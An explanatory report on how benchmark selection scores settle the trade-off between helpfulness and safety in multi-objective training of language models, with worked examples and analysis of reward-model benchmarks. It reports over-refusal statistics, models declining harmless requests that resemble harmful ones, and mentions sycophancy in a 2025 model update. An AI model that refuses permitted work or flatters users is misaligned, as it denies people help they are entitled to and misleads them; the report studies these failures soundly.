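# How validation benchmarks settle value trade-offs in multi-objective training

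## Background: training for several goals and keeping one model

Multi-objective training means training one AI model towards several goals at once. The makers of a chatbot usually want it to be helpful, honest, safe and brief, but improving one of these qualities can worsen another. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) gives informativeness against conciseness and helpfulness against creativity as examples. Developers handle such conflicts partly by producing many versions of a model, each with a somewhat different balance between the goals, and comparing their scores on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers often keep the version that scores best.

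Training a chatbot to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones already involves two goals that can conflict. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, illustrate this with the questions "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that reacts to the word "shoot" will refuse both. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), strengthening safety training so that a model rejects more harmful prompts may also make it reject harmless prompts with similar wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program).

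### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The resulting model can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 course lecture, Lambert recalls that evaluators had to put several worked examples before a question to get such a model to follow the pattern and answer.

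Developers then fine-tune the model on example requests and the answers they want it to give. They answer the question about photography with a list of good viewpoints and the question about shooting someone with a refusal.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. For maths or code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the result. No program can check helpfulness this way, so developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers. They usually train it on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins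 to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

An objective is one measurable goal of training, such as the share of harmless requests that a chatbot answers. In pretraining and fine-tuning, objectives enter through the data mixture, the shares of different kinds of text or tasks in the training data. A developer who doubles the number of refusals among the examples will probably get a more cautious chatbot, even without stating caution as a goal. Objectives are easier to see in reinforcement learning, because each can have its own reward model. The number of objectives has also grown. According to Lambert, post-training, the work that follows pretraining, widened from chat to maths, code, factuality and safety in 2023–24.

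Ordinary reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, however, and two reward models supply two. The simplest remedy is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × (helpfulness reward) + w₂ × (safety reward)

Turning several objectives into one number in this way is called scalarization, and w₁ and w₂ are the weighting. Suppose a borderline question has two possible answers. The cautious answer has rewards of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, and the full answer has 0.8 and 0.5. With equal weights of 0.5, the cautious answer totals 0.55 and the full answer 0.65, so training favours the full answer. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, the totals become 0.69 and 0.59, so training favours the cautious answer.

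*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the field's first attempt to resolve such conflicts, followed by a shift towards methods that keep the rewards separate and look for a range of good compromises. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives one reason for the shift. It says that people hold conflicting objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, "with no natural scalarization". The two goals don't determine their own weights, so a person or a procedure has to set them.

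A scheduler is a rule that changes the weights or the data mixture during training. For example, it might raise the safety weight whenever the model starts to help with too many harmful requests.

Each weighting, mixture or scheduler a developer tries gives a different training run, and each run yields a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ten runs with twenty checkpoints each produce 200 models, and the developer can create more by averaging the parameters of several models into a merge. A candidate is any model the developer is choosing between, whether it is a run, a checkpoint, a merge or a release version.

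### Dominated candidates and real trade-offs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports measurements for the chatbot that must both answer and refuse. Anthropic tested its models on harmful and benign prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless-response rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the model's response did not facilitate the harm, and the over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that the model declined. Anthropic measured both rates with and without the system prompt of its consumer site claude.ai, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation.

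| Model | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai | Harmless responses, bare model | Over-refusal, bare model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 99.20% | 1.54% | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 98.79% | 0.55% | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 98.29% | 0.99% | 97.71% | 0.40% |

These are finished products, not candidates from a single project, but the comparison works the same way. On claude.ai, Opus 4.8 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on both objectives, so it "dominates" Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who cares only about these two objectives will prefer it, whatever weight they give to each. Discarding a dominated candidate is a technical decision that requires accurate measurement and a complete list of objectives, but no view about which objective matters more. Completeness matters because Sonnet models cost less than Opus models, and a buyer who counts price as a third objective may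 reasonably still consider Sonnet 4.6.

On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 would give about 41 fewer harmful responses than Opus 4.8 per 10,000 harmful requests, but about 99 more needless refusals per 10,000 benign requests. Both models lie on the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Choosing between them requires judging how bad a harmful response is compared with a needless refusal, and measuring the two rates more precisely would not settle that.

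Without the system prompt (right-hand columns), Sonnet 5 does worse than both other models on both objectives, so it is dominated even though it is on the front under another test condition. The choice of test condition can therefore decide which candidates remain before anyone weighs the goals.

Some conflict would remain even in a very accurate model, because a request can leave its purpose uncertain. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, sets out the standard rule for decisions of this form. For the chatbot, let q be the probability that a request is harmful, c₁ the loss from a needless refusal and c₂ the loss from helping with a harmful request. Refusing whenever q is at least c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) minimizes the expected loss. A developer who considers helping with harm nine times as bad as a needless refusal should therefore refuse when the probability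 is 10% or higher, while one who considers them equally bad should refuse at 50% or higher. The two developers can use the same correct probabilities and still build different chatbots.

Many differences between existing models do not involve a conflict of this kind. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 models with public parameters. On OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, refused 0.80% and gave unsafe answers to 0.16%. The difference in unsafe answers is within the margin of error, but Qwen refused far fewer benign prompts, so a developer choosing between the two on these results would not have to accept more unsafe answers to get fewer refusals.

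Compared with Qwen-2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1-7B has about half a percentage point less over-refusal (0.26%) but almost thirty points more harmful compliance (29.71%). Few people would accept that trade-off, but rejecting it is still a value judgement, if an easy one. In the full set of OR-Bench results, only Mistral-7B (0.04% over-refusal and 13.79% harmful compliance) and Qwen-2.5-32B (0.17% and 0.00%) are not dominated by another model.

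Across the 21 models, the two rates are almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures do not trade off in any predictable way. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the sample mixes models from many developers, some of them worse than others, and a poor model can have both failures. For example, Airavata refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones. A single developer who has already removed the avoidable errors may well face a trade-off among the remaining candidates.

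Even dominance can be hard to establish. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI models to judge the answers, and the models' judgments correlated almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). A candidate could therefore be dominated under one model's judgments but on the front under the other's.

Better training can also push the front outwards. Kim and Kim split the refusals in safety-training data into a boilerplate statement and a rationale, and found that training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety at a comparable level. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 combined high harmless-response rates with some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Such gains are welcome however one ranks safety against helpfulness, but developers still have to choose a point on the improved front. For the filters around its model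 Fable 5.1, Anthropic openly chose "a wider safety margin" against cyber misuse and accepted that the filters would block some benign uses.

### Validation data and test data

Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning depends on one simple trick, which is to split the data into a training set and a test set. Careful developers also set aside a validation set. They fit the model's parameters on the training data, compare candidate models on the validation data, and use the test data only to report how good the chosen model is. A validation benchmark is thus a test that developers use to choose between candidates before the final evaluation.

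Developers keep test data separate because the winner's score is usually too high. Lambert reports a standard deviation of 1.48 points across repeated runs of the same model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If a developer runs 20 equally good candidates once each and the errors follow a bell curve, the best score will be about 2.8 points above the true level on average. Scores on test data that played no part in the choice do not have this bias.

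A validation benchmark is part of the training procedure, because validation also uses data to choose the model's parameters. In training in the narrow sense, an algorithm picks one setting of the parameters from an immense number, and in validation a developer picks one from perhaps 200 candidates. With a different benchmark, the developer may release a different model. Selection has less influence than training in the narrow sense, since a choice among 200 candidates carries less than eight bits of information and cannot produce a behaviour that none of them has. But where the candidates differ mainly in how they balance the goals, the choice determines that balance.

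Lambert, who worked on the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, says that every training decision in the course rests on benchmark numbers, including the choice of data mixes, hyperparameters (settings of the training process, such as its step size) and which checkpoint to release. Lambert estimates that AI companies tune their models against about 50 prioritised tests, and says that they report a public subset at the end and that none discloses which public benchmarks it used for tuning and which it held back. Lambert adds that comparisons by human users also inform releases, for qualities that benchmarks cannot measure.

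With fifty results for each of 200 candidates, a developer needs some way to get from a table to a winner. A selection score is the single number by which candidates are ranked and one is kept. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) contains a ready example, although its purpose there is to compare training methods. It takes 500 benign requests and a set of harmful ones, and combines the refusal rates on both into an F1 score, a standard measure that penalises misses and false alarms together. If a model refuses a share h of H harmful requests and a share b of B benign requests, the score works out as

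F1 = 2hH / (hH + bB + H)

The score rises as the model refuses more harmful requests and falls as it refuses more benign ones. The formula has no weight for safety or helpfulness, but it does include the numbers of prompts, H and B.

### The thesis and the opposing view

This report tests the thesis that a selection score brings back the single objective that multi-objective methods try to avoid. A developer who ranks every candidate by one number in effect maximises some weighted combination of the goals, whatever happened earlier in training. The weights depend on which tests the benchmark contains, how many items each has, and how their results are combined. If the thesis is right, the people who assemble a validation benchmark help to decide how many needless refusals users must accept in exchange for safety, perhaps without having discussed it.

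Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a shared score is a fair and practical way to choose a model. A company that ships one model has to choose one point on the front, and a score that treats all candidates alike leaves less room for favouritism than a discussion among managers. Benchmarks also let people who disagree about much else work on the same problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes them as the dominant method for both evaluating models and coordinating research programmes, and repeats Hardt's phrase for them, the "iron rule" of machine learning.

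Gans gives this side some conditional support from economics. The paper's main result favours training a model without built-in preferences and applying them afterwards, because a single fixed weighting is less flexible when goals vary. But building preferences in can serve people better when they find it hard to apply their own, and hardly any chatbot users are in a position to set a refusal threshold. The defence is strongest when everyone affected can see the score and how it is put together, which is often not the case if Lambert is right about undisclosed tuning.

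## How choosing by one score fixes the exchange rate between goals

A developer who tunes a weighting by benchmark runs two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is a training run. It takes a weighting λ, with one number λᵢ for each objective fᵢ, and looks for the model with the highest weighted sum:

x*(λ) = the model x that maximises Σ λᵢ fᵢ(x)

The outer loop is the search around it. The developer trains one model for each of several weightings, runs them all through the validation benchmark and keeps the model with the highest selection score. Suppose that this score is a weighted sum too, as any average of test results is:

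B(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, ran such an inner loop as a baseline. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 eleven times, moving the weights for harmlessness and helpfulness from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The eleven runs took about 102 hours of processor time. Their own method took nine hours because it trains a single model that takes the weights from the prompt. That model's answers also illustrate the effect of λ. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it lists animals such as deer and ducks when all the weight is on helpfulness. At equal weights it adds advice about licences and local law, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refuses.

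If every weight is positive and training finds the maximum of the weighted sum, x*(λ) lies on the Pareto front, because any model that was better on one objective and no worse on the others would have a higher weighted sum. With a perfect inner loop, the outer loop therefore only chooses between trade-offs.

### Why the search cannot beat the benchmark's own weights

The proof takes two lines:

1. For any λ, x*(λ) is one of the possible models, so B(x*(λ)) ≤ max B(x).
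2. x*(w) maximises Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x), which is B(x), so B(x*(w)) = max B(x).

Other weightings can tie with λ = w, but none can score higher. A developer who trains eleven models and keeps the one with the best average of helpfulness and harmlessness gets the model that a single run at equal weights would have produced. The other ten runs are useful for mapping the front, but they do not affect which point on it the developer chooses.

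The proof assumes that training finds the true maximum and that the benchmark measures the same objectives as the training reward, and neither is quite true in practice. A weaker statement holds without these assumptions. Ranking any set of candidates by B picks the one with the highest Σ wᵢ fᵢ, however the candidates were produced, so the weights in the score settle the trade-off even if training used no weights.

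Some selection scores are not weighted sums. For any smooth score, small changes in two objectives cancel out when

(∂B/∂f₁) df₁ + (∂B/∂f₂) df₂ = 0

The exchange rate, meaning the number of points of f₁ that offset one point of f₂ in the score, is therefore the ratio of the partial derivatives, (∂B/∂f₂) / (∂B/∂f₁). For a weighted sum this is w₂/w₁ everywhere. For other scores it depends on the candidate's values of f₁ and f₂. The F1 score from the background section is an example. If there are equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and a model refuses a share h of the harmful ones and b of the benign ones, then one point less over-refusal offsets the loss of h / (1 + b) points of harmful refusals. The rate is 0.82 for a model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of benign prompts, but 0.5 for one that refuses half of the harmful prompts and no benign ones. Few people who use an F1 score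 will have worked out these rates.

A curved score can also select models that no weighted sum would. If three candidates score (90, 60), (74, 74) and (60, 90) on two goals, every weighted average gives the highest score to one of the outer two, while the product gives it to the middle one. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, list this as a known limit of training with weighted sums, which can reach only the parts of a Pareto front that bulge outwards. They did not find it a problem in their experiments.

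### A worked example

Suppose a developer has five candidates, none of which dominates another, and scores each out of 100 for helpfulness and for refusing harmful requests. The three right-hand columns give the selection score for different weights on helpfulness, with the remaining weight on refusal.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Refusal of harm | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
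| 1 | 90 | 60 | 69.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 86 | 74 | 77.6 | 80.0 | **82.4** |
| 3 | 80 | 82 | 81.4 | **81.0** | 80.6 |
| 4 | 70 | 88 | **82.6** | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| 5 | 55 | 92 | 80.9 | 73.5 | 66.1 |

At equal weights the exchange rate is one to one. Moving from candidate 2 to candidate 3 loses 6 points of helpfulness and gains 8 of refusal, which raises the score. Moving on to candidate 4 loses 10 points and gains 6, so candidate 3 scores highest. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, each point of helpfulness is worth 2.33 points of refusal, and even the move from 2 to 3 lowers the score. The measurements are the same in all three columns, but a developer who weights helpfulness at 0.7 instead of 0.3 ships a model with 16 more points of helpfulness and 14 fewer points of refusal.

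An outsider who knew all five results could also infer the helpfulness weight from the developer's choice, but only roughly. Candidate 3 wins for any weight between 0.375 and 0.571, so if the developer released it, the outsider could conclude only that the weight was in that range.

A committee that picked candidate 3 after a discussion, without computing any score, would have accepted an exchange rate in the same range. A selection score also fixes the rate before anyone has seen the candidates and applies it to every later choice. Defenders of benchmarks value this as protection against favouritism, but it also means that many choices in a row can depend on a rate nobody discussed.

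Some methods postpone the choice of weights. Lee and colleagues leave it to whoever writes the prompt, though someone still has to choose the default for users who state no preference. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) keeps five validation metrics separate while it tunes the data mixture for a reward model, and looks for mixtures that are good in the Pareto sense. But to reach a particular part of the Pareto front, it needs a preference vector, such as 0.96 on one metric and 0.01 on each of the other four.

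### Goals that the score leaves out

A goal that is missing from the selection score has a weight of zero, but that does not mean that selection leaves it alone. Suppose that across the candidates, the selection score and the omitted goal follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that the omitted goal has a standard deviation of σ. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the average then differs from the average on the omitted goal by ρσz, in expectation. The winner among N independent candidates is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. Compared with a random pick, choosing the winner therefore changes the omitted goal by

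ρ × σ × m(N)

With a correlation of −0.5, a standard deviation of 2 points and ten candidates, m(N) is 1.54 and the omitted goal falls by about 1.5 points. With 200 candidates it falls by about 2.7 points, which is less than twice as much for twenty times as many candidates. The loss grows faster when selection is repeated. If each round starts from the last winner and the spread stays the same, five rounds of ten candidates lower the omitted goal by 7.7 points.

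The sign of the correlation matters as much as its size. When an omitted goal is positively correlated with the score, choosing by the score improves that goal too. This is probably true of many omitted goals, because better models tend to be better at most things. The danger is greatest when candidates are about equally capable and differ mainly in how they balance goals, because a gain on one goal is then more likely to come with a loss on another. Noise in the score weakens the effect. If half of the variance in the score is measurement error, a true correlation of −0.5 shrinks to about −0.35, and the loss with ten candidates shrinks to 1.1 points. A developer can estimate ρ by measuring the omitted goal once on the existing candidates, but has to think of the goal first. Avoiding sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, was one such omitted goal when OpenAI updated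 its GPT-4o model in 2025.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a reward that covers only some of the attributes people care about, and give the conditions under which optimising it indefinitely drives overall utility arbitrarily low. Picking the best of 200 models is much weaker optimisation, and the normal formula is a better guide to it. Their remedy is still relevant: utility can stay higher if people revise the reward as they see its results. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on their model and finds conditions under which an objective can be catastrophic even when it includes all the attributes that humans care about.

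### When the weights in the score decide little

The exchange rate does not affect the choice if one candidate dominates the others. It also has little effect when the goals trade off along the Pareto front at about the same rate as in the score. Very different models then have nearly equal scores, and the choice between them depends on something other than the weights.

Noise often affects which candidate is chosen. In the example, candidate 3 beats candidate 2 by one point at equal weights. If each selection score carries random error with a standard deviation of 1.48 points, the figure Lambert gives for repeated runs on GPQA, candidate 2 will score higher than candidate 3 about 32% of the time. The weights then change the odds of choosing each candidate but don't determine the choice. Over many choices the noise averages out, so the effect of the exchange rate still adds up.

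### Why tuned training weights do not reveal values

According to the proof, the best training weights equal the weights in the score, but this often doesn't hold in real training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to find diseases in chest X-rays and assumed that pneumonia should count 99 times as much as any other class. They trained one set of networks with those weights and another without them, then adjusted the second set's predictions. On the weighted loss, where lower is better, the networks trained with the weights averaged 0.805 over five runs and the others averaged 0.749. Training without the weights and adjusting afterwards gave the lower average loss in all seven of their settings, including two with ordinary photographs.

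Autor and colleagues explain that the weights have two effects. They set how cautious the network is, as intended, but they also raise all its pneumonia predictions. The loss then falls less when the network gets better at telling cases apart, so training improves this skill less. Gans points to another cause, the penalties developers add to keep a model simple. These do not grow in step with the weights, so the same cost ratio can produce different behaviour in different models.

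A tuned λ may therefore not show how much a developer values each goal. A developer whose tuned weighting puts 0.8 on harmlessness may care about both goals equally. If the helpfulness reward runs from 0 to 10 and the harmlessness reward from 0 to 1, weights of 1 and 10 treat the two alike, though they look like a tenfold preference for harmlessness. Tuned weights can also compensate for an objective that the model learns slowly, or one on which it memorises the training data. Royer and colleagues found that the best weights were rarely uniform even when the selection score was a plain average, and *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) connects good weights with technical properties such as gradients of similar size.

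Even when λ differs from w, multi-objective training still has a single objective, the benchmark score B, in which w sets the weights. The outer loop tries different values of λ until B is as high as it can get, so the search corrects λ for all these technical effects and returns a model that suits w. The training weights have their own influence only to the extent that the search is narrow, since a developer who tries three weightings can choose among only three models.

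### Whether real candidates lie along a front

This matters in practice only if developers face candidates that balance the goals differently. The most direct evidence that they do comes from a study of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that an agent could carry out carelessly. One asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but does not give the new dose. The model Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and entered it in the records, which earned 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose instead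 and earned 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. A selection score with more than two thirds of its weight on helpfulness would rank the guess higher.

Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The training targeted safety, helpfulness, one after the other in either order, or both at once. Plaut trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, using three random splits and different models to score the training data and the tests. Across all configurations, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation.

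The table runs the selection on real candidates, using the published scores for the model Phi 4. The scores come from Plaut's looser training setting and are averaged across the two evaluators. The last three columns use the same helpfulness weights as the worked example.

| Training of Phi 4 | Helpfulness | Safety | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.44 | 1.54 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 2.17 |
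| Helpfulness only | 2.55 | 1.55 | 1.85 | 2.05 | **2.25** |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.02 | 2.40 | 2.28 | **2.21** | 2.13 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.98 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 2.19 | 2.10 |
| Safety only | 1.66 | 2.66 | **2.36** | 2.16 | 1.96 |
| Both at once | 1.90 | 2.28 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Each of the three weights leads to a different choice of model. At the extremes, the choices are a model trained only on helpfulness and one trained only on safety. The middle column, with equal weights, is close to the flat case because the three configurations with a separate round of safety training lie within 0.05 points of each other. A little noise could therefore determine whether the chosen agent scores 2.02 or 1.66 for helpfulness.

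The last row, which covers training on both goals at once, is relevant to the proof. For this training, Plaut kept pairs in which one response had a clearly higher average of safety and helpfulness, which amounts to weighting the goals equally. The proof implies that the result should rank first when the selection score also uses equal weights. It did not for any of the four models, although it came very close for two of them. This may be due to a shortage of data, because only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs met the condition under the two evaluators, compared with more than 10,000 for each goal alone.

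Plaut's trend line does not hold for every agent, since one that looks up the missing information before acting can score 3 on both safety and helpfulness. Before any of this training, Plaut also ran 28 existing models through the benchmark. With GPT-5 mini as the evaluator, GPT-5 beat every other model on both goals except GPT-5.2, which was 0.02 points more helpful and 0.16 less safe. A developer choosing from that list would take GPT-5 unless helpfulness had almost 90% of the weight. With the other evaluator, Qwen 3 32B, four models lie on the front, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 tie exactly at equal weights. The trend line thus describes one training method applied to four fairly small models, a limit Plaut acknowledges. But most selection takes place in a similar situation, because a developer's own candidates usually come from one method and one base model.

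Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared training methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (offering a constructive alternative when refusing). They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an older model, on example answers, then applied four methods to the same mix of ordinary and safety data. PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model, while DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from preference data directly. They also tested the fine-tuned model with best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks one of 16 answers. A larger model judged the results, and on a sample of 1,920 answers its judgments matched those of human experts 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity.

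The table gives their error rates when the answers have little randomness. False refusals are also called over-refusals, and false acceptances are harmful requests that the model answered. The "familiar" prompts come from the same source as the safety training data, and the false refusals come from an unfamiliar test set.

| Method | False refusals | False acceptances, familiar prompts | False acceptances, BeaverTails | False acceptances, DataAdvisor |
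|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.2% | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 | 0.9% | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 0.8% | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 0.9% | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 2.2% | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

On false refusals and the BeaverTails prompts, PPO dominates fine-tuning alone, best-of-16 and ORPO, so no weighting of the two errors could justify picking any of those three. KTO, PPO and DPO remain on the Pareto front. PPO beats DPO only if the score weights a false refusal roughly four times as heavily as a false acceptance, or more. This trade-off disappeared when Janiak and colleagues let the models answer with more randomness, because PPO's false refusals rose to 5.2% and DPO was better on both measures.

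The conflict is clearer in the other dimensions. DPO tends to produce long answers, which helps it offer alternatives when it refuses but makes its ordinary answers wordy. A selection score that covered safety and proactivity but not conciseness would favour DPO, and users would get wordier answers. PPO best balanced proactivity and conciseness, while DPO and KTO led on factuality. Janiak and colleagues conclude that no method "uniformly dominates".

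Some pairs of goals, however, leave little trade-off for a score to settle. Lee and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the original, using two reward models that scored answers almost independently. Many of the weightings they tried gave dominated results.

The comparison by Janiak and colleagues also shows that the choice of method can depend on the prompts used to measure each fᵢ. On familiar prompts, KTO accepted fewer harmful requests than PPO, 4.5% against 6.1%, with almost the same rate of false refusals. A developer choosing between them on that test, at equal weights, would have kept KTO, but on the DataAdvisor prompts KTO accepted 37.1% and PPO 0.4%.

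## What a benchmark's make-up says about priorities

Few benchmark designers state how much each goal should count, but anyone can work out the weights from a benchmark's published description. RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models, was also published with explanations for many of its design choices.

### The weights in RewardBench

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench as the first toolkit for comparing reward models. Each item has a prompt and two answers, one of which is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the better answer higher. A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores tends to give the kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly.

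The safety section has 740 pairs of answers. In 490 of them the better answer is a refusal: 100 dangerous requests, 100 offensive ones, 154 harmful prompts from a dataset called XSTest and 136 from one called Do-Not-Answer. The other 250 pairs, also from XSTest, have harmless prompts with alarming words in them, and the better answer responds. Every pair counts equally, so

Safety score = (490 × accuracy on refusing + 250 × accuracy on answering) / 740

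A one-point gain in accuracy on the answering pairs therefore raises the safety score by only 250/490, or 0.51, times as much as a one-point gain on the refusal pairs. Suppose one reward model is right on 95% of the refusal pairs and 70% of the answering pairs, while another is right on 85% and 88%. The first gets a safety score of 86.6 and the second 86.0. If the two kinds of pair had equal weight, the scores would be 82.5 and 86.5, and a developer would pick the second.

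The final score is a weighted average of five section scores. Four sections have full weight, and the fifth, made up of older preference datasets, has half.

| Section | Pairs | Share of final score | Weight of one pair (Reasoning = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 22.2% | 4.0 |
| Chat Hard (trick questions, subtle differences) | 456 | 22.2% | 3.1 |
| Safety | 740 | 22.2% | 1.9 |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 1,431 | 22.2% | 1.0 |
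| Older preference sets | about 17,200 | 11.1% | 0.04 |

In RewardBench, the Chat and Reasoning sections count equally, although Reasoning has four times as many pairs. Lambert and colleagues write that they divided the data into sections to "reasonably weigh different aspects" of a reward model's performance. They halved the weight of the older sets because of "noise, lack of clearly defined tasks, etc." Within Reasoning, they raised the weight of the 447 maths pairs to match the 984 code pairs, so that the two abilities "are weighed equally in the final number".

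These reasons are sensible, but they concern data quality and the balance between topics. The designers corrected for code pairs outnumbering maths pairs by 2.2 to 1, but not for refusal pairs outnumbering answering pairs by 2.0 to 1. In the final score, refusing has a weight of 14.7% and answering 7.5%. That ratio comes from the sizes of the datasets, though someone could defend it by arguing that helping with harm is worse than a needless refusal.

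A missing result also changes the weights. The reward model Prometheus 8x7B has no result on the older preference sets, so its score of 75.3 is the mean of the other four sections. Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B has a higher mean on those four, 77.2, but its weak result on the older sets lowers its final score to 74.8, just below Prometheus.

### Two later benchmarks with different weights

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) keeps RewardBench's main subjects but arranges them differently. Its final score averages four domains equally: chat, safety, maths and code. Maths and code together therefore make up 50% of the score, whereas in RewardBench they shared one section and made up 22%.

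The safety domain has 284 prompts that a model should refuse and 157 that it should answer. If all the prompts were pooled, a one-point gain on the prompts it should answer would count 0.55 times as much as a one-point gain on those it should refuse. Averaging each group first would make the two gains count equally. Switching from pooling to group averaging takes one line of code and nearly doubles the relative weight of avoiding needless refusals.

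Domains with the same name can also test different things. RewardBench's chat pairs mostly set a stronger model's answer against a weaker one's. In RM-Bench's chat domain, both answers come from the same model, and one contains a planted factual error. For example, one answer correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, while the other says entanglement. Liu and colleagues also wrote every answer in three styles (short, long, and long with formatting) and compared each correct version with each wrong one. In a third of these comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, was right in only 46.6% of that third, which is worse than guessing. RM-Bench thus gives considerable weight to resisting polished but wrong answers, a goal with no separate section in RewardBench.

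*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor from much the same team as the original, went further on safety. Its overall score is the unweighted average of six domain scores: factuality (475 items), precise instruction following (160), maths (183), safety (450), focus (staying on topic; 495) and ties (102). The ties domain checks that a reward model has no strong preference among equally correct answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. Most items have one good answer and three bad ones.

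In each safety item, the good answer declines the request and the three bad ones comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get full marks on these items. In RewardBench, answering harmless but alarming prompts made up 7.5% of the final score. It now has no weight in the safety domain, and none of the other five domains is about refusals. A developer who chose a reward model by this benchmark would need another test to notice that the model was too cautious.

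Malik and colleagues wanted a "fair unopinionated benchmark" on debatable questions of safety, so they checked every safety item by hand and dropped categories on which views differ, including subjective matters and requests that treat the model as human. But leaving a question out gives it a weight of zero, and some debatable judgements remain. One item asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark counts refusal as correct because of the risk of infection. Others might prefer an answer with advice on hygiene. However, Malik and colleagues found that the vast majority of recent models already follow the refusal guidelines they used, so the judgements are at least common among developers.

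They also faced a trade-off within single items. Their instruction-following prompts add a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and they were unsure whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint beats a good one that breaks it. They took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that quality would be about equal, and removed the constraints that hurt quality most. This design can keep the data from encoding how much quality a constraint is worth, but the benchmark then cannot measure how a reward model handles the conflict.

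Users of a benchmark also change its make-up. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties domain because it does not fit the paper's set-up, in which a judge picks the best of four answers. If the domains are weighted equally, this raises each remaining domain from 16.7% to 20% of the score. Leaving the ties domain out of the results that Malik and colleagues published moves the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from sixth place to third.

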